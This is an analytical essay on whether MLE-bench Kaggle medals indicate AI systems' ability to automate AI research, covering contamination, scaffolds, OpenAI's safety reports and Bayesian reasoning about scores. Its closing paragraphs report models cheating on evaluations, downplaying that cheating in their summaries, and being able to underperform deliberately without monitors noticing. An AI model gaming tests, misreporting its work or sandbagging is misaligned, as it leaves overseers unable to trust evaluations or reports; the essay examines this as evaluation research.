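For a person, a medal is decent evidence of more than skill at competitions. Contests last for weeks or months, and competitors are free to quit. Someone who finishes in the top 10% has usually had to learn about an unfamiliar subject, fit the work around a job, and drop ideas that were not improving the score. These habits are useful in research. People who are good at one kind of demanding technical work are also more likely than average to be good at another.

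It is hard to establish how contest winners do at work afterwards, because people remember the ones who did well. For example, Ilya Sutskever, one of the 2012 ImageNet winners, later co-founded OpenAI, and NVIDIA employs a team of leading Kaggle competitors. Comparing colleagues inside one company does not solve the problem and can even reverse the answer. Suppose a company hires people who have either won contests or done outstanding work elsewhere. Everyone hired without a contest win must have done outstanding work, while the winners need not have. The winners will then look worse than their colleagues, even if contest winners do better work than other people in general.

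Medals are weaker evidence of research ability in an AI system than in a person, as the first results on MLE-bench showed. Kaggle's top rank, Grandmaster, requires five gold medals. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that o1-preview won an average of seven golds in one pass through the benchmark's 75 competitions. A person with seven golds would have been a strong candidate for a job at an AI lab. But o1-preview failed to submit a valid file in 17% of its attempts, which a Grandmaster would hardly ever do. Chan and colleagues warned against reading too much into the comparison with Grandmasters, partly because some of the competitions had never awarded medals.

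An agent can reach a gold-medal score with a different mix of abilities than people use. It may have read the solutions, and its scaffold may supply abilities that the model lacks.

### How much of a medal is memory?

Contamination means that a test's problems or solutions were in a model's training data. Every competition in MLE-bench is public, and so are thousands of write-ups and notebooks. Chan and colleagues looked for effects of contamination in three ways.

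MLE-bench tested whether GPT-4o did better on competitions it was more familiar with, which would suggest that it was relying on memory. A model tends to give a higher probability to each word of a document that it saw in training. The paper therefore measured familiarity as the average probability that the base version of GPT-4o gave to the text of each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are typically the winners' explanations. It found no relationship between familiarity and performance.

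They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name and every mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones. They then used a plagiarism detector to compare each medal-winning program with the 50 leading public notebooks for that competition, and found no copying.

These tests were sensible but limited. The two medal rates have standard errors of 0.6 and 1.0 points, so their difference has a standard error of about 1.2. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of two points, almost a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. Rewriting the description also leaves the data unchanged, so a model might still recognise a competition from its column names or images. A plagiarism detector finds only copied code, so it would miss an agent that remembered a winning approach, such as boosted trees with a certain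 feature, and wrote new code for it. Chan and colleagues acknowledged this and offered no guarantee about later models.

The limit to one model is probably the most serious. GPT-4o won few medals, and knowing how someone won a competition is little use to a model that can't carry out the plan. Later models can carry out such plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the model got the description of a known flaw in a browser engine and failed to build an attack that used it. It then recalled a different flaw, from a later year, and broke in through that one. OpenAI concluded that Astra's perfect score on this test might be inflated, and made a second version from flaws published after the model's training data ended. Astra was far ahead of its predecessor on that version too.

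This last result suggests that in competitions, too, contamination can inflate scores a good deal without explaining progress. Testing models on new problems can show whether it does. OpenAI has since done this with Kaggle by including competitions from 2025 and 2026 in its revised test, though these will help only until a model trains on them.

### What the scaffold supplies

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds on the same 75 competitions:

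| Scaffold | Built for | Attempts that won a medal |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Kaggle competitions | 8.7% |
| OpenHands | General use | 4.4% |
| MLAB | General use | 0.8% |

With GPT-4o as the model, the best scaffold won eleven times as many medals as the worst. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview inside AIDE only doubled the rate. Much of the difference between scaffolds came from how long they kept the model working. The general-purpose scaffolds often let the model finish early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until the time ran out or the agent had made 500 attempts.

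A person who wins a medal supplies that persistence themselves, but here it came from AIDE's loop, which was written for this kind of task. The loop works because the next step in a competition is always to try to raise the score. In the shadow evaluations, the set-up could not provide the next step, and the agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A medal won with AIDE is weak evidence about whether a model would have kept working sensibly without it.

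Scaffolds have grown more elaborate since. In 30 MLE-bench competitions, the system that Hambardzumyan and colleagues built at Meta beat an average of 81.5% of the human entries after 24 hours, compared with 72.7% for the best earlier system. Besides its fixed validation split, it had eight GPUs at once and a program that kept a population of solutions and made new ones from the best. But it also did well on a set of 20 more varied research tasks, beating the best published result on six. So a scaffold built around competitions can also work on other tasks, at least when those tasks are scored.

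Medal rates also depend on the choice of competitions. Weco AI reported in 2024 that its system, AIDE, beat more than half of human competitors on Kaggle. Chan and colleagues tested models of that time on their own selection of 75 competitions, and the models beat the median competitor only about a tenth of the time. The researchers attributed the gap to their selection being harder.

### Did the medals come first?

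The medals came first. The best medal rate rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026, and nobody thinks AI systems had automated AI research by then. Whether the medals were an early warning depends on what followed, and on whether people learned anything from them that they did not learn from other signs.

AI use inside labs grew over the same period. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* cites a 2026 figure from Alphabet that AI generates half of the new code at Google. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, reports that most people he meets at frontier labs write code entirely through AI systems.

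All of these reports come from companies that sell AI, and all are about code. An agent's share of the code can overstate its share of the work. An engineer who decides what to build, describes it to an agent and reviews the result may have written none of the code but made every important decision. An agent may also write longer programs than a person would, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, which raises its share of the code without replacing any human work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds that it is unclear how far good scores lead to higher productivity when an agent has to work within a real organisation.

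Judgments from 2026 put research ability further behind. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in the summer and judged that it would not enable fully automated AI research. According to Clark, OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. When it released GPT-6 Astra that month, it rated the model below a good mid-career research engineer. Such an engineer is a higher bar than an intern, so the model could still have met the goal, but both the goal and the rating are far below a system that builds its own successor.

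Other measures rose along with the medals. By Clark's figures, scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real faults in software, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in spring 2026. CORE-Bench scores rose from a fifth to nearly 100% in fifteen months, and METR's time horizon grew throughout. Any of these would have given much the same warning as the medals. Medals also reflect general progress in agents, and nobody has shown that they rise earlier than the other measures or follow research more closely.

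The larger problem is judging how far off automated research is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats scores on such tests as leading indicators, which change before the thing they indicate, but notes that they can show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is. To estimate that, people would need to have seen medal rates rise and research become automated several times, and this has not yet happened once. Scores also stop being informative as they near the maximum. The best medal rate almost quadrupled from October 2024 to February 2026, and it cannot do so again even if the next models improve as much.

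### MLE-bench in OpenAI's safety reports

Developers can interpret medals cautiously, and OpenAI, which made the test, has used it in a fairly limited way. With each new model, the company publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety testing. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks AI self-improvement as a danger and sets levels called High and Critical. OpenAI defines High in this category as the ability of a high-performing mid-career research engineer, and reaching it triggers extra safeguards.

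The 2025 system card for GPT-5 used 30 of the 75 competitions. The April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 also used 30, chosen for interest and variety from those with less than 50 gigabytes of data and under ten hours of work. Success meant winning at least a bronze medal. OpenAI concluded that the results on this test and three others ruled out High capability, but the sentence stating this conclusion refers to the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and was evidently left over from that model's card.

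By July the tests themselves were wearing out. OpenAI replaced two of the four with the GPT-5.6 release, added three, and rebuilt MLE-bench.

| Test | What the agent does | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Enters Kaggle competitions | 30 competitions | "Revised", 72 problems |
| Internal Research Debugging | Finds 41 bugs that took OpenAI researchers hours or days | Yes | Yes |
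| Monorepo-Bench | Reproduces changes to OpenAI's own code | Yes | Dropped, as scores neared the maximum |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Explains past failures that delayed projects | Yes | Dropped, as some problems had no findable answer |
| KernelGen 1P | Writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | No | Yes |
| NanoGPT | Speeds up the training of a small language model | No | Yes |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Trains a base model to do better on a benchmark, in five hours | No | Yes |

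The revised MLE-bench keeps the most informative of the old competitions and replaces the rest with newer problems, such as a 2025 contest run by the Arc Institute, a biology research centre. It no longer awards medals. Instead, OpenAI has a system with extra computing power produce many strong solutions to each problem, then reports where a model's solution ranks among them. The agent may check its score on the hidden test up to three times. The new version is better at separating strong models from one another, but it drops the comparison with human competitors that made medals easy to interpret as a warning.

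OpenAI draws modest conclusions from the newer tests. The NanoGPT score is the fraction of the original training time that the agent removes, and the best human solution removes 72.38%. OpenAI writes that Astra's improvement on this task "does not demonstrate the ability to design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". Astra solved 78% of the 41 bugs, up from about half for GPT-5.5 in April. This was still below the level OpenAI regards as indicating High, and the company rated Astra below High overall.

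The rating changed ten weeks later, in November, when OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High and its smaller companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to decide whether a model is High from a group of "additional informational assessments". This is sensible for tests that are no longer enough to decide a rating but still show whether a model has improved.

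OpenAI's November rating is the strongest evidence so far that medals give early warning. Medal rates passed 60% by February at the latest, and nine months later OpenAI judged that one of its models had the ability of a mid-career research engineer. But research engineers mostly carry out other people's research plans, and medals were always most likely to predict that part of AI research. OpenAI also made the test, built the model and defined the ability level. METR and others can check parts of such a judgment, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

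### Why a low score tells more than a high one

Using the test to rule High out, as OpenAI did early on, is better justified than using it to rule High in. A system that could do all of AI research would almost certainly do well in Kaggle competitions, because AI research requires the same coding and validation skills, but a system that does well in the competitions may be unable to do much else.

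Some assumed numbers make the difference clear. Suppose that before any test, people think there is a 20% chance that a new system could automate AI research. Suppose also that a system that could would get a high score 95% of the time, and a system that could not would get one 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems:

- 200 could automate research, and 190 of them score high.
- 800 could not, and 400 of them score high.

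Of the 590 systems with high scores, 190 could automate research, so a high score raises the estimate from 20% to 32%. Of the 410 with low scores, 10 could, so a low score lowers it to 2.4%.

The result depends most on how often a system that could not automate research scores high anyway.

| Chance that a system unable to automate research scores high | Chance of automation after a high score | Chance of automation after a low score |
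|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 21% | 11% |

In 2024 the top row was a reasonable guess. Most people would have assumed that a system winning medals in 70% of competitions could do much else, which is roughly what Chan and colleagues wrote. Agents have since reached that rate, but agents built on strong models have also failed at open-ended research or needed a human to supply the idea, as in the test that asked them to rediscover a published training method. This evidence favors the bottom rows, where a high score hardly changes the estimate. A medal rate of 76% is therefore much weaker evidence today than it would have been two years ago.

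A low score rules something out only if the testers got the best out of the model. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and the three scaffolds that Chan and colleagues tried show how far below a model's actual ability such a bound can be. A company that wants reassurance has a reason not to look very hard for a better scaffold. If poor scaffolding gave a system that could automate research a low score 30% of the time instead of 5%, the chance that a low-scoring system could automate research would rise from 2.4% to 13% in the middle row.

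The numbers also hold only if scores reflect honest attempts, which is uncertain for recent models. The UK AI Security Institute built a version of these tasks called ImpossibleMLEBench, which gives a model a machine-learning problem and tells it to aim for a score nobody could legitimately reach. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol often described its strategies on these tasks as cheating, but it then played them down or left them out when it summarised its work. METR did not trust the time horizon it measured for the same model because the model cheated so much on METR's software tasks. Undetected cheating lets more systems that cannot do the work get high scores.

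A model could also score low on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, and the model's accuracy did not drop. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing. OpenAI has not reported the model doing this unprompted. Even so, a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence of low skill than the same score from GPT-4o was.
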